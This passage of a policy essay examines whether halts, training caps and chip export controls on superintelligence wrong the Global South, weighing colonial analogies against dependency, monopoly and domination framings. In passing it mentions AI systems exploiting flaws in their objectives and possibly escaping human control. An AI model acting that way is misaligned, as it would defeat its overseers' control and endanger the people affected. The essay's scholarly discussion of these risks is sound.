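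Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, define a severe AI risk more precisely. It must be able to kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause losses equal to 5% of a country's GDP. The harm must also be sudden and would not have happened without advanced AI.

They measure losses against GDP because leading developers set their economic thresholds at hundreds of billions of dollars. A loss of $200 billion would be about 6% of Britain's annual output but 150% of Kenya's. For São Tomé and Príncipe, Africa's smallest economy, the 5% threshold is about $40 million. A purely economic disaster could therefore ruin a small country without counting as catastrophic under the developers' safety policies.

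Ireri and colleagues explain how such a disaster could happen using three factors: the hazard (the source of danger), the vulnerability that lets it do harm, and the exposure that brings it into contact with people. In one pathway, the hazard is someone who uses AI to mass-produce incitement, perhaps tailored to local ethnic divisions. The population is vulnerable because it has few fact-checkers and little experience of digital media. Radio, text messages and word of mouth then expose people without internet access to the incitement, and the violence spreads faster than a weak state can respond.

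People who have never used AI could die in this way, which is good support for the first premise. But it would be hard to show that the violence required AI, since broadcasters helped incite the Rwandan genocide of 1994 without it.

Ireri and colleagues also looked for a distinctively African form of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, and found none. African languages and conditions may reveal failures that developers missed elsewhere, but a model that exploits a flaw in its objective can do so in any country.

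### Who gets a say

Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown in November 2026. Mia Mottley, the Barbadian prime minister, said small states often have no chance to comment on rules that affect them, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said 111 of the countries at July's Global Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI.

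Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the 2026 UN General Assembly, up from three in 2017. But none of these meetings had the power to stop a company in California from training a model.

National law offers limited protection. Mottley wants buyers to have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign model in an emergency. This could protect Barbados from a service it bought, but not from a dangerous system running abroad. Abungu and colleagues point out that users can get around a national block with a virtual private network, and conclude that Southern governments need to influence highly capable AI while companies are still developing it.

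Choosing between American and Chinese suppliers doesn't give countries much say either. For many of them, as Chatham House puts it, both represent a similar force of foreign technology.

Most Americans and Chinese people also have little influence over AI companies. UNSW BusinessThink's *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race* describes the Statement as a call to stop "a small group of well-funded actors" from making irreversible decisions for all humanity. The consent argument therefore applies more broadly but is less distinctively anticolonial. Still, Americans, unlike Kenyans, can at least vote for a government with authority over the developers.

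### Shared risks and uncertain benefits

Lechuga López and Lara (2026), in *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, imagine three futures for the South under artificial general intelligence. In the best, a person anywhere can get expert medical advice and teaching. In the worst, rich economies no longer need the South's workers or markets and bypass them. They think the most likely future is in between, with AI mostly enriching people who are already well off.

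They expect automated systems to favour people with standardised digital records. An AI-run lender might refuse a loan to a street trader without such records, and the trader would then have no repayment history to show the next lender. This exclusion could happen without anyone intending it, and it could begin long before machines can do the trader's job. Prosperous people in Lagos or São Paulo might do very well in the meantime.

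The third premise is only that poorer countries could not *count on* the benefits, which is a modest claim, since no agreement guarantees them a share. Leading countries could also make this premise false more easily than the others, by binding themselves to share the benefits. Supporters of a halt would then have to rely more on the danger and the lack of consent.

### Risk without consent as domination

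People regularly impose risks on others without asking permission, as drivers do to pedestrians, and a rule that required everyone's consent to every risk would forbid most of modern life. A defender of the fourth premise can reply that superintelligence poses a larger risk and that the harm would be more permanent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites surveys of expert opinion for the view that AI has around a 10% chance of causing human extinction. Even a 1% chance would mean 80 million expected deaths among eight billion people. Pedestrians can also vote on traffic laws and sue a careless driver, while a Kenyan has no comparable power over an American AI company.

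Developers might answer that they understand the risk better than the public does. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) draws on political philosophers who reject this kind of claim. John Rawls holds that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Viehoff argues that expertise, even when real, does not confer political authority. The paper is about whether a superintelligence could legitimately govern people, but the point about expertise applies at least as well to a company that wants to build one.

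A critic who calls the risk colonial also has to connect it with colonial history. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) write that global powers, including "neo-colonial tech giants", have long undermined the sovereignty of African peoples. They conclude that Africa has every reason to focus on sovereignty in its technology and its foreign relations. A foreign company that exposed Africans to a grave risk for its own purposes would arguably be continuing this history, though Segun and colleagues don't draw that conclusion about superintelligence.

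### Critics who stop short of a halt

Karen Hao, the American journalist who wrote *Empire of AI*, told the AI Now Institute that Silicon Valley operates much as the old empires did. She said AI companies seize land, labour and data from most of the world and influence what scientists publish about AI's limitations. In her account, they also claim a civilising mission and say they need supreme control over AI because a "bad actor" might otherwise use it to destroy humanity.

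Hao therefore sees the fear of rogue AI as part of the companies' justification for their power. She also denies that artificial general intelligence is a scientifically grounded concept, according to Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman*, so she would probably not accept the first premise as it stands. Supporters of a halt can still agree with much of her criticism. The companies argue that they must build AI first because it is dangerous, and supporters of a halt reject that inference. AI could also become dangerous even if no one agrees on what counts as general intelligence.

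Hao prefers small, specialised AI. Her example is Te Hiku Media, a Māori-language broadcaster in New Zealand, which built a speech recognition tool to transcribe its archive. It consulted its community throughout and refused to give the recordings to large technology companies. A cap on giant training runs would be very unlikely to affect such a project. But a country that builds only small systems is still exposed to whatever the US and China build.

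An essay published by the Global Center on AI Governance traces the idea of a single path to general intelligence to post-war development policy. US President Harry Truman described the Global South as "underdeveloped", and Western industrialisation became the model for every country to follow. The essay argues that the pursuit of more advanced AI repeats this pattern, with Congolese children mining minerals and Kenyan workers moderating content. It says that, without radical change, the pursuit is "predicated on Africans' exploitation".

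The essay also questions the goal. In Zambia, for example, intelligence includes social responsibility, so a machine that surpassed everyone at abstract reasoning could still be unintelligent by local standards. This is a reason to want other kinds of AI. Better pay for miners and moderators would answer the charge of exploitation, but it would not make superintelligence any safer.

Only the signatory's post, of the works in this table, supports a prohibition.

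| Work | Proposal |
|---|---|
| *The perpetual technological cage* | A prohibition on superintelligence unless there is a global consensus |
| Abungu and colleagues | Expert study groups, national policies, and coalitions to press AI companies and Western governments |
| Segun and colleagues | Policy centred on human rights, an African AI Safety Institute, public education, tests in over 25 African languages, and a yearly African Union forum |
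| Ireri and colleagues | Safety tests that reflect African conditions and that local researchers can afford to run |
| Hao's interview with the AI Now Institute | Small, local AI systems in every country except the US and China |
| Global Center on AI Governance | Several possible futures for AI, with more kinds of knowledge and fair labour |

### A halt run by the same powers

A halt run by the US and China would affect billions of people who had not agreed to it. MIRI's draft would give those two countries the deciding votes. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal from the American non-profit AI Futures Project, also depends on a deal between them to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), the plan would spread power across more companies and countries, but the two leaders would still have to agree first.

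One reply is that refraining from a dangerous act doesn't require the consent that the act would. If a factory owner decides without consulting the villagers not to store explosives beside their village, they have no complaint. A halt is also much easier to reverse than superintelligence.

This reply works for limits that the US and China place on themselves. It doesn't justify rules they would impose on others, such as letting their inspectors refuse a training run in Nairobi. It also doesn't justify the two of them deciding between themselves to end the halt, because that would bring back the original risk. Anyone who supports a halt on grounds of consent should therefore want other countries to have a vote on ending it.

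A supporter might still accept a halt run by the two powers as second best, since the likely alternative is a race between them. MIRI makes a similar comparison. It concedes that its agreement creates some risk of authoritarianism but judges that risk smaller than on the current path.

### Medicine and growth

Delaying AI could lead to more deaths in countries with few doctors. Ireri and colleagues report that sub-Saharan Africa has 1.55 physicians, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization says universal coverage requires 4.45. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the Bridgetown summit that AI needed to spread faster, especially in the Global South.

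A halt aimed only at superintelligence would leave existing tools in the clinics. The clinics may need reliable electricity more than they need more capable AI, since only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have it. In *Plan A*, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, economic growth roughly doubles every year even while superintelligence is on hold. MIRI's proposal is much stricter, and MIRI admits that the world would forgo some beneficial AI under it.

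How much a delay costs depends on what superintelligence could do. Suppose it would end malaria as soon as it arrived. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children, so a ten-year delay would cost about six million lives. That is 0.075% of the world's population. The delay would therefore save lives on balance if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. But if superintelligence would prevent all deaths, which now number about 60 million a year, the delay would have to reduce the risk by 7.5 points. (Counting future generations would make extinction worse and favour the delay.)

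The consent argument is about who should make this trade, and people in the Global South might choose to go ahead. Abungu and colleagues cite a study in which people in Brazil, China, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in the Global North did. They treat this trust as a weakness because it could make people easier to manipulate. Still, anyone who defends a halt on grounds of consent would have to accept a well-informed vote to end it.

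### Present harms

Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, complains that discussions of AI safety have focused on speculative existential risks and paid too little attention to present harms. The New Times' *The Global South can't afford to sit out the AI debate* gives an example of such a harm. Some Tuareg people use single or clan-based names, which a system built for Western names may reject. Richard Seymour's *The extinction pitch* (2026) makes a complaint similar to Okolo's about AI researchers who warn that their own products could end humanity.

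Attention is scarce, especially in a small ministry. Segun and colleagues found concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 26.8% of the states they considered. But work on severe risks can also help with present harms. For example, testing whether a model will write ethnic incitement in an African language can help counter hate speech today as well as a future massacre. Okolo also co-wrote the severe-risk paper with Ireri, so the complaint is about priorities and does not dismiss large-scale dangers.

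These dangers also concern people in the Global South. Cyril Ramaphosa told other BRICS leaders that AI developers themselves warn that systems could escape human control, according to allAfrica's *Ramaphosa Warns Artificial Intelligence Could Become Too Powerful to Control* (2026). In the same month, an African technology publication ran *Could AI threaten humanity?* (2026), in which Adoyi asked eight people whether AI might eventually kill everyone.

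A halt would do little about the harms that worry Okolo, though. Companies could keep running their existing models, so a Tuareg applicant might still be unable to complete a form, and the people who label data could still earn very little. But fewer giant training runs would probably reduce demand for new data centres and the minerals and water they use. That gives critics who care mainly about present harms some reason to support a halt, although they would also need labour, privacy and discrimination laws that cover systems already in use.

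## Where the comparison with colonial extraction fits poorly

If a halt would reduce demand for minerals and water, it seems odd to call it colonial extraction. A critic can reply that taking and withholding are parts of one system, in which poorer countries supply the inputs to AI and buy back the results. On this view, a limit on compute takes nothing itself but protects that system by keeping those countries from acquiring computing hardware.

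Common Dreams' *Oligarchical AI Neocolonialism* (2026) draws the comparison with Lancashire, whose mills spun imported cotton and sold cloth around the world. It argues that countries whose banks, courts and hospitals run on foreign-owned servers could end up paying rent on their own minerals, water and data. This is the strongest form of the comparison, but some of the similarities it depends on don't hold.

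### Taking and withholding

A country has less than before when a foreign company takes its copper, but it loses nothing it already had when it can't buy chips. Withholding chips therefore wrongs a country only if it had some claim to them. Supplying the inputs to AI might give it such a claim, but the critic would then have to show that the countries supplying the inputs are the ones going without chips, and the two groups only partly overlap.

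The comparison fits poorly for data work. Casilli (2017), in *Digital Labor Studies Go Global*, cites a study of 60,000 transactions on the freelancing site oDesk, in which work flowed mostly from India and the Philippines to the US, Australia, Canada and the UK. Neither India nor the Philippines is among the five countries in the American licensing rule of November 2026. China, the main target of the controls, is a rival AI power. The argument fits the Congo much better, because it exports cobalt and faces a near-ban on chips. Brazil and Indonesia are in between, because both export minerals and now need licences.

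Withholding chips can also reduce what a company takes. The planned data centre at Pecém in Brazil would need land, electricity and water. In 2025 members of the Anacé, an Indigenous people who live nearby, protested that the authorities had not consulted them. If the licensing rule delays the project, the Anacé may be better off while Brazilian AI companies are worse off.

Poorer countries also withhold resources. Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2020 so that companies would build smelters there. In 2025 the Democratic Republic of Congo suspended cobalt exports to raise the price, and later replaced the suspension with quotas. Hardly anyone calls these measures colonial, so a critic who calls chip controls colonial has to object to more than the withholding, such as the difference in power between the two sides.

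### Data, chips and model weights

Economists call a good "rival" if one person's use of it prevents another's. Land is rival, so the people a coloniser drove off it could no longer farm it. Data is non-rival, so if a company copies a thousand hours of Swahili radio to train a speech model, the broadcaster still has its recordings, and a Kenyan start-up could train on them too.

In *Data Rich*, Hao (2026) quotes Keoni Mahelona and Peter-Lucas Jones, who run the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media. They say that colonisers took Māori land and tried to sell it back, and that companies are now doing the same with data. Their complaint is about control and price, so it applies even though copying leaves the original in place. The broadcaster may still lose something, because selling its recordings or refusing to share them is worth little once a copy is in circulation. But the remedy differs, because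 a community that keeps control of its archive, as Te Hiku did, avoids most of the harm, whereas people who have lost land need it returned.

Chips resemble land more than data does, because a chip in Texas can't also be in Nairobi. When factories can't meet demand, selling a chip to one buyer means another goes without. The January 2026 rule on sales to China reflects this by protecting American buyers' share of the supply. However, nobody took the chips from Kenya, and manufacturers make far more of them every year, while the supply of land is more or less fixed. The owner in Texas can also rent the chip by the hour to someone in Nairobi, while keeping control of it.

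Model weights, like data, can be copied at almost no cost. An American company that gave Kenya a copy of its best model would still have the model, so it can't cite scarcity as a reason to withhold the weights, only profit or danger. If a halt let the leaders keep their existing closed models, they could share those models without losing any capability, though they would lose revenue and their relative advantage. If they also considered the models safe enough to keep running, danger would be a weaker reason to refuse, but still a reason, since a thief or a hostile government can misuse a copy more easily than a monitored service.

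### Companies and governments

Couldry and Mejias, Kwet and Birhane all mainly blame corporations. But governments impose compute limits, and chip companies often oppose them because the limits reduce their sales. Nvidia publicly attacked the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. It had also designed the H20, a weaker chip that complied with the restrictions on China, and The Cairo Review says it reportedly tried to design another compliant chip in May 2025.

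Companies and governments weren't neatly separated in colonial history either. Slobodian writes in The Ideas Letter that corporations with royal charters led the first phase of imperial conquest, from the Dutch East Indies to New France, before empire became mostly a state project. But a charter typically gave a company the exclusive right to trade with a place, while an export control forbids companies to trade there. The closest thing to a charter in current American rules is the exception that lets US-based companies equip data centres in Brazil without a licence.

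AI developers also have different interests from chip makers. A developer that competes with Chinese models gains when Chinese companies are short of chips, and Anthropic has publicly called for tighter controls. A critic could argue that export controls benefit American AI developers at the expense of American chip makers. That argument would be much harder to make about a low compute cap or a halt, which would restrict the developers themselves.

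### Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and China

The US cannot make advanced AI chips alone. It needs Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and fast memory that comes mostly from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung. Taiwan and Korea were both Japanese colonies until 1945. Their governments helped to build chip industries within a few decades, and much of the world now depends on those industries. The US still has great power over the supply chain because it provides designs, software and parts that the others need, and it has used that power to restrict what Dutch and Taiwanese companies may sell. So the US also puts pressure on the Netherlands, a former imperial power, and on some of the richest economies in Asia.

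China is even harder to classify as coloniser or colonised, since chip controls hurt it and it also exports AI to poorer countries. *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* (Couldry and Mejias, 2021) accounts for this by giving data colonialism two poles, China and the West, and criticises Kwet for saying little about Chinese companies in Africa. This account is more accurate than one with a single American empire, but it makes the charge of colonialism against export controls harder to defend. If China is a coloniser, American controls on China are part of a contest between two colonial powers. Such contests can still hurt third countries, as the licensing rule for Malaysia and Thailand does.

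Ownership of finished AI products doesn't follow the division between North and South very closely either. *The UK Has 602 Data Centres* (Illingworth, 2026) uses two rankings from August 2026, one of the 50 most popular consumer AI products on the web and one of the 50 most popular on phones, which together include 81 separate products. Americans own 36 of them and Chinese companies own 18. The UK has the second-largest number of data centres in the world but owns none of the products. Germany, Japan and India, with 585, 269 and 348 data centres respectively, own none either, so by this measure the UK and Germany are in the same position as India. The count leaves out business and military AI, and Illingworth could not trace 14 of the products to any headquarters.

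Mohamed and colleagues warned against this kind of oversimplification in 2020. They list "North and South" and "powerful and oppressed" among the binaries that careless use of decolonial theory can produce. They also warn against grand narratives of injustice and against speaking for the oppressed, and they recommend adding economic analysis and other kinds of history. Their warning applies both to critics of compute limits who assume that Brazil and China have the same interest in cheap chips and to supporters of a halt who assume that everyone in the South wants protection from superintelligence.

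A critic could fairly reply that Germany and India are not equally vulnerable. Germany is richer and belongs to the European Union, whose market American companies badly want to keep, so it would have more ways to retaliate if the US cut off both countries. But this is a difference in bargaining power, which a country's colonial past predicts only roughly.

### A ban that costs the strongest country most

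Colonial powers usually took things because someone at home profited, but the US would lose more from a halt than any other country. A government that wanted to exploit poorer countries through AI probably wouldn't start by stopping its own developers.

Britain's suppression of the slave trade is a troubling precedent, though. Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807, when British merchants were among the largest traders. The ban was right, and it cost them a great deal. The Royal Navy then patrolled the West African coast to stop other countries' slave ships. In 1851 it attacked Lagos, and ten years later Britain annexed the city, justifying this partly by the need to suppress the trade. Lagos became part of colonial Nigeria.

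A powerful country can therefore give up something valuable for a good reason and later use the same reason to justify ruling others. The precedent is an argument against letting the US and China decide alone when to use force against someone else's AI work, but not against the two countries stopping their own.

### Minerals, data work and data centres

The comparison fits the supply of materials and labour much better. *Decolonization is not a metaphor* (Tuck and Yang, 2012) defines "external colonialism" as taking parts of Indigenous worlds, including plants, animals and people, to build the colonisers' wealth. Its modern examples include minerals for high-tech devices. By this definition, some of the mining behind AI is colonial in a fairly literal sense.

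Hao explains that governments agree to such arrangements because a country without capital can most easily get a place in the AI industry by offering its people, minerals and data. She attributes the lack of capital partly to colonial dispossession, and objects that calling these countries "data rich" presents an old and unequal exchange as an opportunity. Her account is consistent with governments knowingly making the best bargain available to them.

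But she gives no figures, and AI's share of the blame differs between minerals. Most cobalt goes into batteries for cars and phones, so a halt to AI development would do little for Congolese miners. AI data centres probably matter more for copper, which they use in large amounts for wiring and cooling. Chinese companies also own several of the Congo's largest cobalt mines, so it is again hard to describe the extraction as purely Western.

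Data work is more clearly connected to AI. *Towards a feminist understanding of digital platform work* (2025) cites Klein and D'Ignazio's finding that people in the Global North hold the prestigious, well-paid positions while people in the Global South hold lower-ranking ones. It adds that within the North, gender, age and migration status produce a similar hierarchy among workers. *Artificial intelligence colonialism* describes unstable, badly paid work in the South that is invisible in the industry's story of progress. This invisibility helps keep pay low, because users who have never heard of data workers are unlikely to ask what they earn.

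The evidence on land, water and power is more mixed. *Artificial intelligence colonialism* also argues that data centres in the South damage ecosystems that climate change has already weakened. Data centres can do more harm where droughts are frequent, but most of the world's AI data-centre capacity is in rich countries, which therefore supply most of the electricity and water. Many of the people who complain about new sites live in places like Virginia. A poor country that hosts a data centre for foreign users has a stronger complaint, because it bears the local harm while most of the profit and services go elsewhere.

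The comparison also holds for rules made without giving the people they bind a say, such as the November 2026 licensing rule and any amendments the US and China might make under MIRI's draft treaty. Colonial governments made laws in much the same way. Other governments do too, but many of the countries with the least influence over AI rules today once had no say in their own laws.

### Colonial powers also withheld

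Colonial rule involved exclusion as well as extraction. Britain's Iron Act of 1750 let American colonists send raw iron to Britain duty-free, but forbade them to build new mills and furnaces for finishing iron or making steel. The colonists were meant to supply the raw material and buy back the finished goods, though many ignored the law. Critics fear a very similar arrangement in AI.

In 1774 Britain also banned the export of machines for making cotton and linen cloth, and it kept some of these restrictions until 1843. They applied to rivals such as France, and later to the independent United States. They were meant to protect Britain's lead, but only partly succeeded. In 1789 Samuel Slater, an English mill worker, emigrated to the United States having memorized the designs, and he helped start the American cotton industry.

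American chip export controls on China resemble the machinery ban, because both are attempts to slow a rival. The licensing rule for Brazil, with its exception for American companies, is a little closer to the Iron Act, but the US has not forbidden Brazilians to make their own chips.

A treaty cap resembles the Iron Act more than an export control does, because it limits what people may build at home. The crucial difference is that the Act exempted Britain, whereas a cap can bind the leading countries too. If Parliament had also closed Sheffield's furnaces, the Americans would have had little reason to complain that Britain was keeping them as suppliers of raw iron. That complaint would apply to a cap that made exceptions for the leading countries.

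Tuck and Yang would probably add that the American ironmasters were colonisers themselves, living on land taken from Indigenous peoples. One power can exclude a group that is itself dispossessing another. Brazil's companies may have a good case against Washington, and the Anacé may have one against both the companies and the Brazilian state.

### Is it colonialism or a metaphor?

These mismatches are part of a wider dispute about calling technology colonial. In *An intellectual history of digital colonialism*, Nothias (2025) traces the idea to earlier precedents and to digital rights activists in the Global South, who developed and popularised it over the past decade. In NYU's *Digital Power Dynamics*, he says these activists inspired much of the later scholarship. The idea therefore did not come only from academics in rich countries, although researchers based in the North led 36 of the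 51 academic texts that García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo reviewed in *Colonialismo digital*.

Nothias defines digital colonialism as a social system in which a few actors use digital technology to extract profit, data, labour and natural resources worldwide. In his account, these actors also make people dependent on their products and impose their values in the name of progress and generosity. His example of this claimed generosity is Facebook's Free Basics. According to internal documents reported by the Wall Street Journal, users in poor countries paid about $7.8 million a month for the supposedly free service between July 2020 and July 2021 because of technical faults.

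An export control fits this definition badly because refusing to sell a product cannot make people dependent on it, although selling it and then threatening to stop can. The part about values is more relevant to a halt, whose supporters also claim to act for everyone's good. A critic can reasonably ask who checks that claim. But supporters of a halt are asking developers to stop making a product, while Facebook was trying to get more people to use one.

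Tuck and Yang object to metaphorical uses of "decolonisation", which for them means returning Indigenous land and life. They argue that people who speak of decolonising schools or methods can feel innocent without giving anything back. On this view, spreading chips more evenly would not decolonise anything in Brazil or the US, and building a public data centre on Indigenous land would make matters worse. They allow that decolonisation could involve seizing some of the empire's wealth in places colonised mainly for their resources. A claim by the Congo to a share of the chips or the profits would come closer to this kind of decolonisation.

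The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò wants to restrict the term "decolonisation" for a different reason. In *Against Decolonisation* (2022), he accepts it for a colony becoming self-governing, but rejects the wider use in which former colonies must purge themselves of every idea or institution with a colonial past. He doesn't deny that colonialism explains some things in Africa today, but he asks writers to specify how it does so in each case and why a colonial explanation is better than the alternatives. He also thinks they overlook what Africans have created with borrowed ideas, as in Nigerian jùjú music, which combines Yoruba traditions with electric and Hawaiian guitars.

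His test gives different results for different facts about compute. Colonial history does not explain the AI Diffusion Rule's favoured list well, since the list included Spain but not Portugal, and South Korea but not India. Washington's security judgements explain it better, even if some look arbitrary. Colonial history explains more about why so few African countries have the capital and electricity for large data centres, although later governments and foreign lenders also contributed. Táíwò's point about agency applies too. An African company that adapts a Chinese open model to local languages is using foreign technology for its own ends, and calling it a victim of digital colonialism would miss most of what it is doing.

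Casilli identifies three mistakes in colonial accounts of digital work: treating any international inequality of power as neocolonial, separating "immaterial" digital work from material production, and portraying formerly colonised countries as passive. He points out that France and Spain, despite their old empires, are not among the big buyers of cheap online labour, while American clients hire people in countries like Pakistan and Ukraine that were traditionally outside the US sphere of influence. He would look for evidence of neocolonialism in such things as Western-style institutions and the adoption of a colonial language.

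There is more evidence of this kind than Casilli allows. India and the Philippines supply much of the online labour, and many people there speak English because of British and American rule. But this evidence supports "coloniality", the term Casilli prefers, better than "colonialism", because an old pattern continues without an empire to enforce it.

Critics have also faulted the data colonialism thesis from opposite directions. Calzati, in *Decolonising “Data Colonialism”*, argues that Couldry and Mejias treat colonialism as a fixed essence and neglect its material history, and that their claims need rethinking for China in particular. The commentary *Data colonialism: compelling and useful, but whither epistemes?* finds the thesis useful but too focused on resources, and says it makes little use of the decolonial insight that Europeans presented their own viewpoint as objective. That insight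 may be more relevant to halts than the idea of extraction is. If a halt ends when scientists agree that superintelligence would be safe, it matters whose scientists they are and what they count as safe.

Couldry and Mejias reply that the two are alike in function, not form. In an interview with LSE Review of Books, they say that colonialism's methods and intensity have always varied, but its function has remained to extract and dispossess. In their 2021 article, they accept that companies collect data without brutal physical violence, but argue that colonisers had always used other means as well, including law and supposedly scientific record-keeping. They say the belief that a few people were entitled to the world's resources was common to all these methods.

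Defining colonialism by its function is a reasonable way to defend the thesis, but it makes the thesis harder to turn against limits, because the function of a cap or halt is not to extract anything. Export controls fit a little better, because the US claims authority over chips that foreigners make with American technology anywhere in the world. A prohibition on superintelligence is nearly the opposite of a colonial claim of entitlement, because its premise is that nobody is entitled to build superintelligence. Another problem with the functional definition is that if it is broad enough to include the refusal to sell chips to China, it will also include a great deal of ordinary rivalry between states.

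In their review, García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo propose separate names for three meanings of "digital colonialism". They suggest "data extractivism" where the term is an analogy for companies taking users' data, and "digital coloniality" where it means a new stage of colonialism with technology companies as the new powers. They keep "digital colonialism" for the continuing domination of countries that Europeans colonised. By this standard, the Congo's position might qualify, but American controls on China would not.

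In the texts covered by the review, proposals for resisting digital colonialism range from moderate reform to "digital degrowth", which means using digital technology on a smaller scale and less intensively. Most of the texts favour reform, but a critic of digital colonialism who supports degrowth has a reason unrelated to superintelligence to welcome a compute cap.

### Other ways to describe the problem

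Critics can object to a limit without calling it "colonial". The nearest alternative is dependency theory, which Latin American economists did much to develop after the Second World War. It connects colonial history with present-day underdevelopment and explains why countries that export raw materials and import finished goods tend to stay poor. One remedy is to make those goods at home behind trade barriers. An export control can unintentionally encourage the same domestic production, as India's PARAM computer and China's chip industry suggest, but only in countries large enough to build an industry.

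The Cairo Review describes the problem partly in terms of *chokepoints*, places in a supply chain where one government or company can cut everyone else off. In AI, it identifies chips, the models themselves, and online access to them. Access is the easiest to control, since smuggled chips can't be recalled. Companies also tend to restrict more than the law requires. The essay compares reliance on online access with Ukraine's dependence on Starlink, the satellite service owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX. This comparison doesn't depend on colonial history, since Ukraine was never an American colony.

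*Monopoly* explains why so few companies lead in AI even where no government interferes. The Cairo Review puts the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 at around $40 million for the training run, and over $100 million including research and staff. Once a company has paid this, serving another user costs very little, so a large company can undercut a small one. Nvidia has about 80% of the market for training chips, and three American companies have roughly 65% of the cloud market. A low cap on training compute would weaken one cause of this concentration. At 10^24 FLOP, the largest permitted run would cost a few million dollars, which many more companies and some universities could afford.

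*Distributive injustice* means that some people have an unfairly small share, whatever the cause. A critic who uses this description doesn't have to identify a coloniser or settle how much of the gap dates from colonial times. Its disadvantage is that it doesn't distinguish a government that blocks a sale from one that merely fails to help.

Political philosophers such as Philip Pettit use *domination* to mean being subject to someone's power to interfere at will. The power is objectionable even if its holder never uses it, just as a slave with a kind master is still a slave. Domination describes what was wrong with the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026, which affected rich and poor countries alike. Restoring access did not solve the problem, because the US government could withdraw it again.

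| Description | Training cap | Export control | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency theory | Limits new imported systems but doesn't create a local industry | Deepens dependence, or forces a large country to make its own chips | Stops dependence from deepening but leaves existing suppliers in place |
| Chokepoints | Explains which governments could enforce it | Explains why the US can restrict chips made abroad | Explains how members could put pressure on countries that refuse to join |
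| Monopoly | Makes it cheaper to compete, unless old models above the cap stay in use | Adds a legal barrier to the high cost of entry | Protects the owners of existing models from better rivals |
| Distributive injustice | Depends on how a treaty shares chips and models | Worst for poor buyers who could otherwise have afforded chips | Depends on who loses future benefits and whether anyone compensates them |
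| Domination | Acceptable if the countries it binds can contest and change it | Objectionable even when the US grants the licence | Removes a risk imposed without consent, but a council of two powers could dominate the rest |

Of these five, only dependency theory makes much use of colonial history. The other four can describe the Congo's weak position in the chip market, but they can't explain why it has large mines and so few engineers. Belgium built railways there to carry minerals to the coast, and gave so few Congolese a higher education that the country had fewer than 30 university graduates at independence in 1960.
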